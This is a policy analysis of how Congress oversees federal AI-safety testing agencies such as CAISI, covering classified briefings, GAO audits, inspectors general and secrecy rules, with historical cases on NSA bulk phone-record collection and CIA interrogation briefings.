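# Classified reports to Congress and GAO audits as checks on AI safety oversight

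## What Congress is trying to check in AI safety

The United States Congress creates federal agencies by law, funds them, and checks how they use their legal powers and money. This checking is usually called congressional oversight. In AI safety, it covers the agencies that test the most capable AI models and must decide what to do when a model can help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into a power company's network or making a biological weapon. A small number of companies, known as frontier developers, build these models.

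AI developers answer to agencies, agencies answer to Congress, and members of Congress answer to voters. People often confuse the first two relationships because both are called "oversight". A government laboratory that tests a company's model is overseeing a developer, while a Senate committee that asks why the laboratory withheld the results is overseeing an agency. Hearings, audits and reports to Congress mostly help Congress oversee agencies, and they can work well even when agencies oversee developers badly. For example, Congress may receive a prompt and complete account of an agency's lack of power to act.

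Congress has passed no comprehensive law on how companies develop AI, as the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* points out. The government relies mostly on companies' consent. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, invites developers to let the government examine an advanced model for 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a major developer may decline and that 30 days may not be enough to find the risks.

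The government can sometimes act without a developer's consent, though. This year the White House used export control law to order Anthropic, one of the leading developers, to cut off foreign users of certain models, and Anthropic cut off everyone to avoid breaching the order. So an agency that did nothing about a dangerous model might have lacked the power to act, or might have had the power and not used it. Congress needs to know which, because a lack of power calls for a new law, while a failure to use existing power may call for a new director.

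### CAISI, the agency in the middle

On the civilian side, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests commercial models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department, and began in 2023, under President Biden, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the federal government now writes "super intelligence" where it used to write "AI." *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) describes this change. The draft bills and most documents about the center use the older abbreviation, CAISI.

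According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI's tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests of their models' capabilities, especially in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models and looks for hidden backdoors in them. In May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access before and after release, but according to the Congressional Research Service they did not provide for a public account of the testing. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart has, and in November 2026 it had no permanent head, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported.

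CAISI's role as industry's main contact in government comes from a designation by the Commerce Secretary. No act of Congress establishes the center, though an amendment that the House Science Committee (2026) took up in June would do so, as would the draft Great American AI Act. Without a statute, a secretary can rename, redirect or empty out the center, and CAISI has recently seen a good deal of this kind of change. It has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying The Information, described a plan to move three senior officials to the White House. A statute could specify whom the center answers to and require it, by name, to report to Congress.

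### A warning that nobody acts on

In a hypothetical case, a federal testing team finds in March that a new model can take over the control software that many water utilities run. The team writes a memo to its director, but nobody warns the utilities or calls the developer, which releases the model in May.

An agency's failure to act on a memo's finding can have several causes that look the same from outside. Somebody may have received the memo and not passed it on. The director may have read it and decided not to act, perhaps after a call from the White House. The agency may have had no rule on who acts on such a finding, or no staff to do it. Congress has eight main tools for finding out what happened, and different tools are suited to detecting different causes.

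How early Congress hears of the matter depends on what the law already requires agencies to report. A notification is a short report due within days of a triggering event. If a law required one for every test result above some level of danger, the committee would get a few lines about water utilities in March, while it still had time to act. A reporting requirement is a duty to send Congress specified information by a set date. Under such a requirement, the case would come up in, for instance, an annual report the following winter, probably as one entry in a count of worrying results. The agency writes both kinds of report, and an official who did not think the memo worth acting on may not think it worth reporting. The duty also has to apply to the right organization. The draft Great American AI Act would make developers notify regulators of serious safety incidents, but that would not inform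 Congress unless the regulators had a duty to pass the news on.

In a classified briefing, officials tell members of Congress secret details in private. Members can ask follow-up questions, which a written report does not allow, and the director would have to explain the silence in person. But members need some idea of what to ask, and they cannot repeat the answers in public.

Once somebody suspects something, a committee can hold a hearing and question officials, usually in public and sometimes under oath. A hearing puts the director's account on the record, but it is a poor way to find out what the director leaves out. For that, the committee needs a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. A subpoena is the best tool in the case of the shelved memo because the committee can use it to obtain the memo and related emails.

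A single member has no such power. Ted Budd, a Republican senator who wanted CAISI's findings published again, could only ask two White House officials to allow this "to the extent possible", in a letter released in June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Committees also have trouble when the executive branch resists. Criminal enforcement of a subpoena goes through the Justice Department, which is part of the executive branch, and a civil lawsuit can outlast the Congress that started it.

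The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is the audit agency of the legislative branch. Its auditors examine how a program works, compare that with what the rules or good practice require, and recommend changes. A GAO audit suits cases where no individual did anything wrong. For example, it might find that an agency had forty alarming test results in two years, followed up on twelve, and never decided whose job it was to follow up. The audit would take months, and although GAO has legal rights to agencies' records, it cannot make an agency accept its advice. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of the government's own AI rules, illustrates the limits. Officials at two White House offices declined to meet the auditors, though one office sent written comments. GAO had made 35 recommendations on AI to 19 agencies in December 2023, and by July 2025 the agencies had carried out four.

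The budget power is the power to grant or refuse an agency money, or to attach conditions to it. It is a modest way of finding things out, though the committees that review an agency's yearly request might notice that the testing team had nobody to follow up its results. Short of passing a new law on the subject, it is the only one of the eight tools that lets Congress make the agency behave differently. Subpoenas and reporting requirements are also binding, but they only compel the disclosure of information.

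The informing tools can influence agencies. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, finds that oversight has a significant effect on how agencies behave, even though Congress is badly designed to provide it. Officials who expect Congress to question them next year have a reason to act differently now.

### Inspectors general

The eighth tool is the inspector general, an official within an agency who audits and investigates it and reports to both its head and Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) counts 70 inspectors general. Most work under a 1978 law that entitles them to their agency's records and lets them subpoena documents. The law also bars the agency's head from stopping an audit, except in some cases on national security grounds, and that exception could well matter for AI.

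In the invented case, an inspector general could trace the memo from desk to desk faster than any committee, perhaps after a complaint from the team that wrote it. The inspector general would then have two ways to inform Congress. The slower one is a twice-yearly report, which goes to the agency's head by the end of April or October. The head must pass it to Congress within 30 days and may add comments but not change the text. The faster one is for "particularly serious or flagrant" problems. The inspector general reports these to the head immediately, and the head must send the report to Congress, unaltered, within seven days, so it is called a seven-day letter. The letter avoids the main weakness of ordinary notifications, because someone other than the responsible official decides whether to report the event.

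Inspectors general, however, mostly investigate only their own agency, and Executive Order 14409 spreads its work across the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency in Homeland Security, and NIST. If the memo stalled while passing between these agencies, each inspector general would see only part of what happened, while GAO could trace all of it. Congress has created special inspectors general who could investigate across agencies, for example for the reconstruction of Afghanistan, but none is operating now. The White House has no inspector general, so none would oversee CAISI officials who moved there. The president can also remove the inspectors general of the large departments after giving Congress 30 days' notice and the reasons.

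### Police patrols and fire alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, argued that Congress may control agencies even if it rarely inspects them. Many scholars in the early 1980s thought Congress neglected oversight, because they looked for routine inspection and saw little of it. McCubbins and Schwartz compared routine inspection to a police patrol, in which Congress examines a sample of what agencies do in the hope of catching or deterring trouble. Congress can instead set up fire alarms by giving citizens, companies and interest groups the rights and procedures they need to watch an agency and complain, and then responding to their complaints. Fire alarms take far less of members' time and direct them to problems that somebody cares about.

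| Tool | What it forces an agency to do | Patrol or alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | Nothing, unless a subpoena backs the invitation | Patrol if routine, response to an alarm after a scandal |
| Subpoena | Testify or hand over documents | Usually a response to an alarm |
| Budget power | Spend, stop spending or meet a condition | Patrol, once a year |
| Reporting requirement | Send stated information by a date | Patrol |
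| Notification | Report an event within days | Alarm, but the agency has to ring it |
| Classified briefing | Nothing, unless a law requires the briefing | Either |
| GAO audit | Open its records, with exceptions | Mostly patrol |
| Inspector general | Open its records, with exceptions | Both |

Some of these placements are debatable. The Federalist Society's *Oversight or Abdication* raises the question of where inspectors general belong. They seem to belong on both sides, because their planned audits are patrols, while their complaint lines and seven-day letters are alarms. The factual premise of the old debate has also shifted, since Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, finds that Congress oversees the executive branch much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had assumed.

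Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on outsiders to complain, is harder to use for AI safety because few outsiders can see a problem. Drivers notice when a highway agency lets a road decay, but in the invented case the water utilities have never heard of the test. The developer probably has, but companies have far more reason to complain about strict supervision than about lenient supervision, so most complaints will tend to be about too much of it. Warnings about too little would have to come from the agency's own staff, who risk their jobs by speaking up, or from independent researchers, who may get access to the model only after its release. Congress therefore has to rely on patrols, meaning its own routine checks, more than in most fields, at least until something goes visibly wrong.

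### Three kinds of secrecy

Outsiders see so little partly because much of this information is secret, for largely unrelated reasons. Suppose the memo about the water utilities has three paragraphs. The first gives the model's score on a secret NSA test, the second describes how the company trained the model, and the third names the flaw in the control software.

A model's score on the government's cyber tests falls under national security classification, an executive branch system that rests mainly on presidential orders. Officials classify information whose release could damage national security, and only people with a clearance and a need to know may read it, sometimes for decades. Executive Order 14409 calls for a classified process to measure models' cyber abilities and, as Senator Budd's office noted, lets the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.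 Officials can also choose not to publish a document, which does not by itself make it classified. The White House has withheld the testing framework it finalized in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The paragraph on training is a trade secret, which is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that the company takes reasonable steps to protect. The secret belongs to the company and lasts as long as the company can keep it. An official who discloses it without legal authority commits a crime. Agencies may withhold it from the public under the Freedom of Information Act, but they may not use that act to withhold it from Congress.

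The flaw in the control software is an unpatched vulnerability, a weakness attackers could use because the software's maker has not yet fixed it. Disclosure mostly follows a custom in which whoever finds the flaw tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair, often 90 days, and then publishes. The case for secrecy is very strong at first and mostly disappears once users have installed the fix, unless the government has classified the flaw in the meantime. Executive Order 14409 sets up a clearinghouse to collect such flaws, and the Congressional Research Service warns that such a collection would itself attract attackers.

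An agency that wants to disclose nothing can mark the whole memo secret because of its first paragraph. However, the classification rules require officials to mark each portion separately, so a committee can ask for the other two paragraphs. By winter, once the software is repaired, there may be no reason to keep the first paragraph secret either.

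## How classified reports and briefings reach Congress

The first paragraph of the shelved memo gives the model's score on a secret NSA test. If Congress does hear about it, several people will have decided who may know the score before a senator reads it. Most of them work for the executive branch, and most of the rest chair congressional committees.

The agency that produces a secret, here the NSA, first sets its classification level. The level is Confidential if disclosure could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be "exceptionally grave," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026). The level determines where people may keep the document and which staff may open it. The official who classifies the document also sets a date for declassifying it, up to 25 years away. If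 the official sets no date, the document is declassified after 10 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025). Even 10 years is a very long time for a fact about an AI model. CAISI may repeat the score in its own memo, but only the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees all the intelligence agencies, can lower its classification.

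### The duty to inform

Until the 1970s, Congress mostly trusted the intelligence agencies to regulate themselves. After press reports that the CIA had spied on Americans, the Senate set up an intelligence committee in 1976 and the House followed in 1977, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*.

The National Security Act specifies what the executive branch must tell these two committees. Under the U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions*, the president must keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones still being planned, but does not need their approval. The president must also promptly report any illegal activity. The U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* puts a similar duty on agency heads, who must also give either committee any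 material it requests for its work and report significant failures in writing.

Agency heads must meet these duties only as far as is consistent with "due regard" for protecting sources, methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters." An agency could interpret those words broadly. But the act also bars anyone from treating it as authority to withhold information from the intelligence committees on the ground that telling them would be an unauthorized disclosure. The two clauses are hard to reconcile, and these sections do not name anyone to settle a dispute between an agency and a committee.

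It is unclear whether the duty covers the NSA's test. The act says that "intelligence activities" include covert actions and financial intelligence, but doesn't define the term further. If the NSA stole a Chinese company's model and tested it, that would clearly count as one. When the NSA tests an American company's product with the company's consent, its lawyers could argue either way. CAISI, a standards office in the Commerce Department, is even further from intelligence work. The duty depends on the kind of work an agency is doing, so a test showing that a model is very dangerous does not trigger it on its own.

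The law is more specific about controlled access programs, which are intelligence programs with extra limits on who may know about them. The Director of National Intelligence must brief the two intelligence committees, the two appropriations committees and the four party leaders on each program at least twice a year. Under a 2024 amendment, an agency may not spend money on a new program until it has notified them. If the NSA ran its AI tests as such a program, those members would have a right to these briefings, but the commerce committees would not.

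### Covert action and the Gang of Eight

The strictest rules concern covert action, which means trying to influence conditions abroad while hiding the government's role, for example by sabotaging a foreign developer's data center. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the president to sign a written finding that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the president may put the finding in writing within 48 hours of the decision, but a finding cannot approve an action that has already happened. The president must normally report the finding to both intelligence committees before the action begins.

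The exception to this rule dates from 1980. President Carter had told neither committee in advance about the attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested that presidents who feared leaks could inform fewer members, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know." Congress then let the president share a finding with only the Gang of Eight when "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests" make this essential. The eight are the party leaders of both chambers and the chairs and ranking members of the two intelligence committees.

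Congress tightened the exception in 2010. The president must now give written reasons for limiting access and, within 180 days, either open the finding to all members of the two committees or state in writing why the limit is still essential. Meanwhile, the other committee members must receive notice of the finding and a general description of it. These conditions are weaker than they look, because the renewed statement goes only to the same eight people and the president can renew it every 180 days indefinitely.

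A president can also give Congress no advance notice. The president must then inform the full committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. In 1991, members of both chambers said this meant within a few days. President George H. W. Bush said he expected to meet that deadline but that the Constitution allowed him to wait longer.

Even the eight cannot forbid a covert action, but they can raise objections with the president in person and urge their committees not to refill the CIA's contingency reserve, which usually pays for an action at the start. According to the Congressional Research Service, Representative Jane Harman complained to President George W. Bush in 2006 that members in such briefings could not take notes, consult their counsel or discuss the issues with committee colleagues.

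A worrying NSA result about an American model would not be a covert action, so the Gang of Eight procedure would not apply. Officials might instead tell only the four leaders of the intelligence committees, known as the Four Corners. This practice is a custom, but the Congressional Research Service notes that it can sometimes satisfy the legal duty to report. It has fewer safeguards than the Gang of Eight procedure because the law does not require a 180-day review.

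### Reading the score

Members of Congress need no security clearance. They have access to classified information "by virtue of their office," according to the Congressional Record's *U.S. Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Rules of Procedure* (2025). House members swear an oath of secrecy once per Congress, but senators do not. Committees and agencies still ask whether a member needs to know a particular secret, so holding office does not entitle members to see everything.

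Staff do need clearances, and few are available. A House member may have two cleared personal aides, neither of whom may see "sensitive compartmented information," which covers much of what comes from intelligence sources. If the NSA put the score in that category, a House member could read it but not discuss it with anyone in their own office. Committee staff can hold higher clearances, so members depend heavily on them, and on the chairs who decide which committee jobs carry a clearance.

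The senator reads the score in the committee's secure rooms, with a Capitol Police officer at the entrance. Documents taken out for committee business must be returned for overnight storage. The committee's security director may require visitors at closed meetings to hand in their notes. The House Intelligence Committee's *HPSCI Rules 119th Congress* is stricter, stating that notes by visiting members and staff belong to the committee and stay in its possession.

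The form in which the secret arrives also matters:

| Form | Who receives it | When the score would arrive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-member briefing | Every member of a chamber | Once leaders think it concerns everyone | Little time for each member's questions |
| Committee briefing | One committee and some cleared staff | When officials offer or the chair asks | Members must know what to ask |
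| Notification | Those the law names | Within days, in March | Short, and the agency judges whether the event counts |
| Classified annex | Committees that receive the report | With the report, perhaps next winter | Late, and readable only in a secure room |

A notification and a briefing work best together, because members learn from the notification that they have something to ask about. A classified annex is better for comparing one year with the next, and outsiders can read the unclassified report it accompanies. But officials can move an embarrassing passage from the report into the annex.

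Congress also writes classified annexes. The Senate intelligence committee attaches one to its report on the annual intelligence bill. Without special approval, the annex may go only to the executive branch, the House intelligence committee and Senate appropriators. A senator on the Commerce Committee might therefore learn the score but never see what the intelligence committee had told the NSA to do about it.

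### What a member can do next

If the score alarms the senator, she can question the NSA's director in a closed session, write a classified letter, or press for a change in the agency's budget. She can also talk to other senators who need to know, without asking permission. House intelligence members may talk to a narrower group, mainly their Senate counterparts and the leaders of a few committees that handle defense and spending.

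She cannot call a computer scientist at a university and ask whether the score is as bad as it looks. This is a serious handicap with AI, because a score means little to someone who does not know how hard the test was or how much help the model had. The Senate rules allow the committee's leaders to approve disclosure to cleared outsiders who support intelligence work, but an agency may already know most of those people and pay some of them.

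A member of Congress who opposes a bill because of a classified score cannot explain her reasons to voters or in open debate. Colleagues who have not seen the score have to trust her without knowing what her objection is based on. The administration can still truthfully say later that it informed Congress.

The restrictions can also cover unclassified information. Members of the House intelligence committee may not disclose anything the committee receives in closed session, "whether classified or not." If officials described the flaw in the water utilities' software at such a session, a member could not simply phone the utilities to warn them, even though the flaw was unclassified.

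### Releasing a secret against the president's wishes

Congress has given its intelligence committees a way out. Section 8 of Senate Resolution 400, which the Senate Manual's *Standing Orders of the Senate* reproduces, works as follows:

1. Any committee member may request a vote on publishing information, and the committee must meet to vote within five days.
2. If the committee votes to publish a secret that the executive branch wants kept, it consults the two Senate party leaders and then notifies the president.
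3. The president has five days to object, personally and in writing, and to certify that the threat to the national interest outweighs any public interest in disclosure.
4. If the president objects, the committee or the two leaders together may refer the question to the full Senate.
5. The Senate debates in closed session, then votes in open session without revealing the secret. It can order publication, forbid it, or leave the decision to the committee.

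If nobody delayed, this would take about a month. The senator could start in March and finish before the developer released the model in May.

House Rule X is similar until the president objects, after which the committee needs the House's permission to publish. If the committee refers the matter to the House and the committee's chair does not bring it up within four days of session, any member may do so (Reynolds 2018, *The Little-Known Rule that Allowed Congress to Release Devin Nunes's Memo*).

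Congress has hardly ever used these powers. Point of Order (2014) found that the full Senate had apparently never voted under section 8. The House committee first used its rule in January 2018, to release a Republican memo accusing the FBI of abusing its surveillance powers, and The New Republic counted a second use within two weeks. According to a House resolution in the Congressional Record (2018), the first vote split on party lines, and the majority initially refused to release the Democrats' reply. President Trump reportedly favored releasing the Republican memo, so that vote was a poor test of whether Congress would defy a president. Neither chamber appears to have used these procedures to override a president's written objection.

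Critics quoted by the Anchorage Daily News (2013) saw the procedure's long disuse as a sign that Congress will not challenge the agencies' claims of secrecy. Reynolds cites Mort Rosenberg, an expert on congressional oversight, who viewed the procedure more favorably. He argued that it creates pressure to compromise because a president must take personal responsibility for the secrecy. Both views may be right, though a threat that Congress never carries out probably loses force over time.

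The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause still protects a member who loses the vote or never gets one. It bars prosecutors and courts from questioning members about their legislative acts. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. The Supreme Court later held that the clause protected Gravel and his aides for their conduct at the meeting, but not for arranging for a private publisher to print the papers. Members therefore have much more legal protection when they disclose secrets in a Senate floor speech than when they give them to a reporter.

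The clause does not protect members from punishment by their own chamber. The Senate's ethics committee can recommend censure, removal from a committee or expulsion. Losing the committee seat may be the most effective deterrent, since the member would also lose access to future secrets. Even an authorized release does not declassify the information, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, because declassification belongs to the executive branch.

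### Does secrecy make people candid?

Defenders of closed briefings reply that Congress learns more from them. Officials can admit in private that a test went wrong or that nobody understands the result, but they answer more carefully when they expect to see their answers in the newspaper. Companies have even more reason to worry about publicity, since rivals could exploit their trade secrets and customers might leave. Because federal testing is voluntary, a company that fears exposure can stop cooperating.

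I find the argument stronger for companies than for agencies, which have no right to withdraw from oversight.

It is also an argument for keeping secrets from the public, which may be necessary to get a developer's cooperation. It does not justify keeping them from Congress, which would defeat the purpose of the briefing.

Presidents have sometimes stretched the argument to cover Congress. In 1990 the first President Bush objected to a clause requiring reports of requests for other governments to help with covert action. He worried about a "chilling effect" on diplomats' sensitive discussions, even though the reports would have gone to Congress. The Senate Intelligence Committee recorded that the chairs of the two intelligence committees had already assured him that they did not mean to cover preliminary contacts. A similar line might work for AI. A law could require reports of test results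 above some level of danger and exempt CAISI's everyday conversations with developers.

Secrecy also makes it easier to mislead. When an official briefs a few members without their experts present, no one is likely to notice a mistake or omission. Officials are therefore most likely to be candid in closed briefings when members can check what they hear by consulting cleared specialists, the underlying documents or an auditor.

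### When the secret goes to a commerce committee

The Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee are CAISI's natural overseers, and House Energy and Commerce has an interest in any law on AI companies. These committees handle far less classified information than the intelligence committees do, and the National Security Act gives them no comparable right to be "fully and currently informed."

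Other House committees depend on the intelligence committee for the secrets it holds. Its chair may share these secrets with another committee's chair, ranking member and one cleared aide from each party, after consulting the Director of National Intelligence. Other members must apply in writing, and the intelligence committee votes on each request. The executive branch can ask the chair to restrict access further. The Senate is more permissive, since its 1976 resolution preserves other committees' authority to obtain "full and prompt access" to intelligence relevant to their work.

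Serving on the Commerce Committee also doesn't allow a senator a third cleared personal aide, as serving on Armed Services, Foreign Relations or Homeland Security does. Only the intelligence committees have the special release procedures, so a commerce committee that wanted to publish the NSA's score would need another route, such as taking the matter to its full chamber in secret session.

Commerce committees, by contrast, need less classified information. They can publicly question developers and independent researchers about CAISI's unclassified tests. For the memo on the water utilities, officials could put the NSA's score in a classified annex and share the paragraphs on training and the software flaw in confidence, which would require no clearances. If officials instead sent the whole memo as a single classified document, the committee's few cleared aides would have to read all three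 paragraphs in a secure room.

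## How secret reporting worked for surveillance, interrogation and nuclear weapons

Rules about secure rooms and cleared aides matter only if members of Congress learn something from classified reports and can act on it. The best evidence on whether they do comes from secret programs that have since become public. Congress received classified reports on the NSA's collection of telephone records and the CIA's interrogation of prisoners, and in both cases most of the change came after the public found out. An older committee that oversaw nuclear weapons knew far more and achieved more, but it also came to promote the industry it was supposed to oversee.

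### Telephone records

From late 2001 the NSA collected records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. The records listed which number called which, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. For more than four years the agency relied on the president's authorization. In May 2006 it moved the program under section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The government argued that all the records were relevant because nobody could know in advance which would lead to a terrorist. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which met in secret and heard only the government's side, renewed its approval about every 90 days.

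The intelligence and judiciary committees of both chambers knew about this. They had received briefings, the court's first order and the government's application for it, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014), a federal body that reviews counterterrorism programs. Other members could not read the order or the application, but all members would have to vote on extending section 215, which was due to expire at the end of 2009.

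The House Intelligence Committee therefore asked for a document that it could show to all members. In December 2009 the Department of Justice (2009) sent five pages and a list of conditions. Members could read the document only in the committee's offices, for a limited period, with committee staff present. They could not copy it or take their notes away. Officials would be nearby at set times to answer questions. Members' personal aides lacked the clearance to help.

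A member who read the paper closely would have learned that the court's orders covered "substantially all of the telephone calls handled by the companies," including calls within the United States. But officials left out important details, as the oversight board later pointed out. The paper contained no legal analysis, so a reader could not tell how the government had stretched the word "relevant" so far. Officials explained that analysts needed a reasonable suspicion about a number before searching for it, but not that one search could open the full calling records of every number within two steps of the target, which usually meant thousands of numbers.

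The paper was also mild about the NSA's mistakes, which it called "technical compliance problems and human implementation errors." That March, the court had found that the NSA's systems were "never adequately designed to comply" with its rules. An automated system had been checking incoming records against numbers that nobody had approved, for example, and NSA lawyers had skipped about 3,000 required reviews (Kris 2014, *On the Bulk Collection of Tangible Things*). The Justice Department and the NSA had discovered the problems themselves and described them to the court and, according to the paper, to the intelligence committees "in great detail." Most members therefore got a much weaker account than a few of their colleagues did.

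Some of the earlier misreporting may have been unintentional. In *Wyden, Udall Statement on Intelligence Officials Lack of Understanding of Bulk Collection*, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, Democratic members of the Senate Intelligence Committee, noted that officials admitted in 2009 they had not fully understood the program. An agency that tests AI models could easily be in the same position, and requiring it to tell Congress what it knows would then be of limited use.

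### Who read the papers

Both intelligence committees offered the 2009 paper to all members of their chambers. In February 2010 Congress extended section 215 for a year. The Department of Justice (2011) sent an updated paper in February 2011, again meant for all members. The Senate committee shared it, but the House committee did not. Congress then extended section 215 for four more years in May 2011.

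The House Intelligence Committee defended itself in *Statement by HPSCI Spokesperson Susan Phalen* (2013). Phalen pointed out that the chairman had invited all members to classified briefings before the vote, and complained that some critics had not bothered to come. She also told the International Business Times, in *NSA FISA Surveillance Programs*, that the paper did not fully explain the program by itself, whereas members at a briefing could ask questions. That is a fair point about briefings but no reason to withhold the paper, since members who had read it would have asked better questions.

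It is also unclear how much members learned. Steny Hoyer, the second-ranking House Democrat, told reporters that he had learned of the program from the news. He had attended a 2011 briefing on the Patriot Act but could not recall whether anyone had mentioned the program, according to The Washington Times (2013). Justin Amash, a Republican first elected in 2010, complained that his large class of new members had received neither paper, according to the Washington Examiner's *Justin Amash*. There appears to be no public count of how many members read a paper or attended a briefing.

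The Director of National Intelligence (2013) nevertheless told Wyden that Congress had been "fully aware" of the program when it renewed the law in 2011. This was true of the committees that had the court's order, but doubtful for the House as a whole. The executive branch was only partly to blame, because it had offered the second paper to every member and a House committee withheld it from the other members.

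### What the informed members could do

Wyden knew about the program and objected to it, but he could not describe it in public. In 2011 he warned that Americans would be shocked and angry to learn how the government was using the Patriot Act, but voters had no way to judge whether he was right (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden Calls for Permanent End to NSA Phone Records Program*). Wyden and Udall also proposed an amendment that would have made the attorney general explain how the government was interpreting the law. It never got a vote, according to Common Dreams (2013).

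The two senators had more success with a less famous program, the NSA's bulk collection of email records under a related law. In the papers of 2009 and 2011, officials told members that the telephone and email programs were "unique in that they can produce intelligence not otherwise available to NSA." According to *Wyden, Udall Statement on the Disclosure of Bulk Email Records Collection Program*, Wyden and Udall spent much of 2011 asking intelligence officials for evidence that the email program worked. Officials could not provide it, and the program ended that year.

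The Director of National Intelligence attributed the decision to "operational and resource reasons," and the NSA's director later said that the agency had started the debate itself, so it is hard to say how much credit the senators deserve. But a program that collected Americans' data in bulk ended without a leak, a lawsuit or a vote. The senators had asked to see the evidence behind a claim that most members of Congress had seen without the evidence, if they had seen it at all.

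The telephone program lasted until outsiders could examine it. The Guardian revealed it on June 5, 2013, using documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. Officials defended it by citing a plot to bomb the New York subway and another terrorism case. The oversight board, which had access to classified files, found no case in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The board also concluded that section 215 did not authorize the program.

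In May 2015 a federal appeals court reached the same legal conclusion in *ACLU v. Clapper*. The government argued that Congress had approved the program by renewing section 215 twice. The judges said Congress could not have approved a program that the public and many members of Congress did not know about. They added that hearing from both sides may have been part of the reason they disagreed with the secret court.

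Congress passed the USA Freedom Act a few weeks later. It ended the bulk collection after a 180-day transition, as the Second Circuit's *American Civil Liberties Union v. Clapper* (2015) explains. The secret court had first approved the program nine years earlier, and the four best-informed committees had not stopped it. Some of their members supported it, and secrecy did not cause that. But secrecy hid the program from the lawyers, experts and voters who might have changed those members' minds.

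### CIA interrogation

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the CIA held terrorism suspects in secret prisons abroad. It subjected some of them to what it called enhanced interrogation techniques, including waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning. The CIA first briefed leaders of the intelligence committees on the techniques in September 2002, after interrogators had begun using them. For the next four years, it mostly limited the details to the committees' chairs, ranking members and a few of their aides.

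These members did receive some real information. According to the CIA's later list of its briefings (CIA, 2009), officials in September 2003 showed Porter Goss and Jane Harman, the chair and ranking member of the House committee, a slide comparing the enhanced techniques with ordinary ones. In July 2004 the CIA's inspector general presented a report on interrogations to them, and officials mentioned waterboarding by name.

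But there was no reliable record of who had heard what. The CIA listed Nancy Pelosi as attending the first House briefing, but she insisted that officials had not told her they were already waterboarding anyone. Bob Graham, who had chaired the Senate committee, checked his detailed daily notebooks for four dates on which the CIA said it had briefed him and found that three of the briefings had not happened. The Los Angeles Times' *Cheney held briefings on interrogation* reported that the CIA's list of briefings also omitted Vice President Dick Cheney, who had led briefings to defend the program when committees were threatening to investigate or end it.

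Members who objected could do little. Early in 2003, officials told Harman that the CIA planned to destroy videotapes of an interrogation. She wrote to the CIA's top lawyer, urging the agency to keep them. The CIA destroyed them in November 2005, and Harman could not have told the public that they existed.

When the CIA began briefing more people in Congress, it at first still withheld details of the program. In March 2006 it briefed five staff members of the Senate committee, and a week later its director, Porter Goss, briefed the full committee. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, officials left out the enhanced techniques and the locations of the prisons. Goss had seen the techniques compared on a slide three years earlier, when he was a congressman. The full committee was told about them on September 6, 2006, so most members learned of them only hours before President Bush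 described the program in a televised speech, which Myers revisits for PBS NewsHour.

The later testimony was more detailed but still unreliable. In February 2008 Michael Hayden, then CIA director, told the committee that the agency had held "fewer than 100 people," as Tate reported for Voice of America. The committee's staff later counted at least 119.

They could do so because they had access to the CIA's records. In December 2007, after the press reported that the tapes were gone, the committee began an inquiry, and in March 2009 it expanded this into a study of the whole program. Staff reviewed more than six million pages over more than three years, according to MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014). They could then compare what officials had told Congress with what interrogators had written at the time.

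The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) concluded that the CIA had given Congress, the White House and its own inspector general inaccurate information about how brutal its interrogation techniques were and how well they worked. The Durango Herald summarized the findings as showing that the agency had "actively impeded or avoided congressional oversight."

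Democratic staff wrote the study, although Republicans took part at the start, as Human Rights First's *Senate Report on CIA Torture* notes. The staff relied on documents and did not interview the officials they criticized. Six Republicans on the committee disputed many of the study's conclusions, but they described their views as an evaluation of it rather than a separate investigation (Chambliss, Burr and colleagues, 2014). According to Time, the CIA disagreed with all but two of the 20 cases the study used to show that the techniques had been ineffective. Even so, John Brennan, the CIA's director in 2014, called it "unknowable" whether the techniques themselves had produced vital intelligence, whereas earlier officials had told Congress with great confidence that they had.

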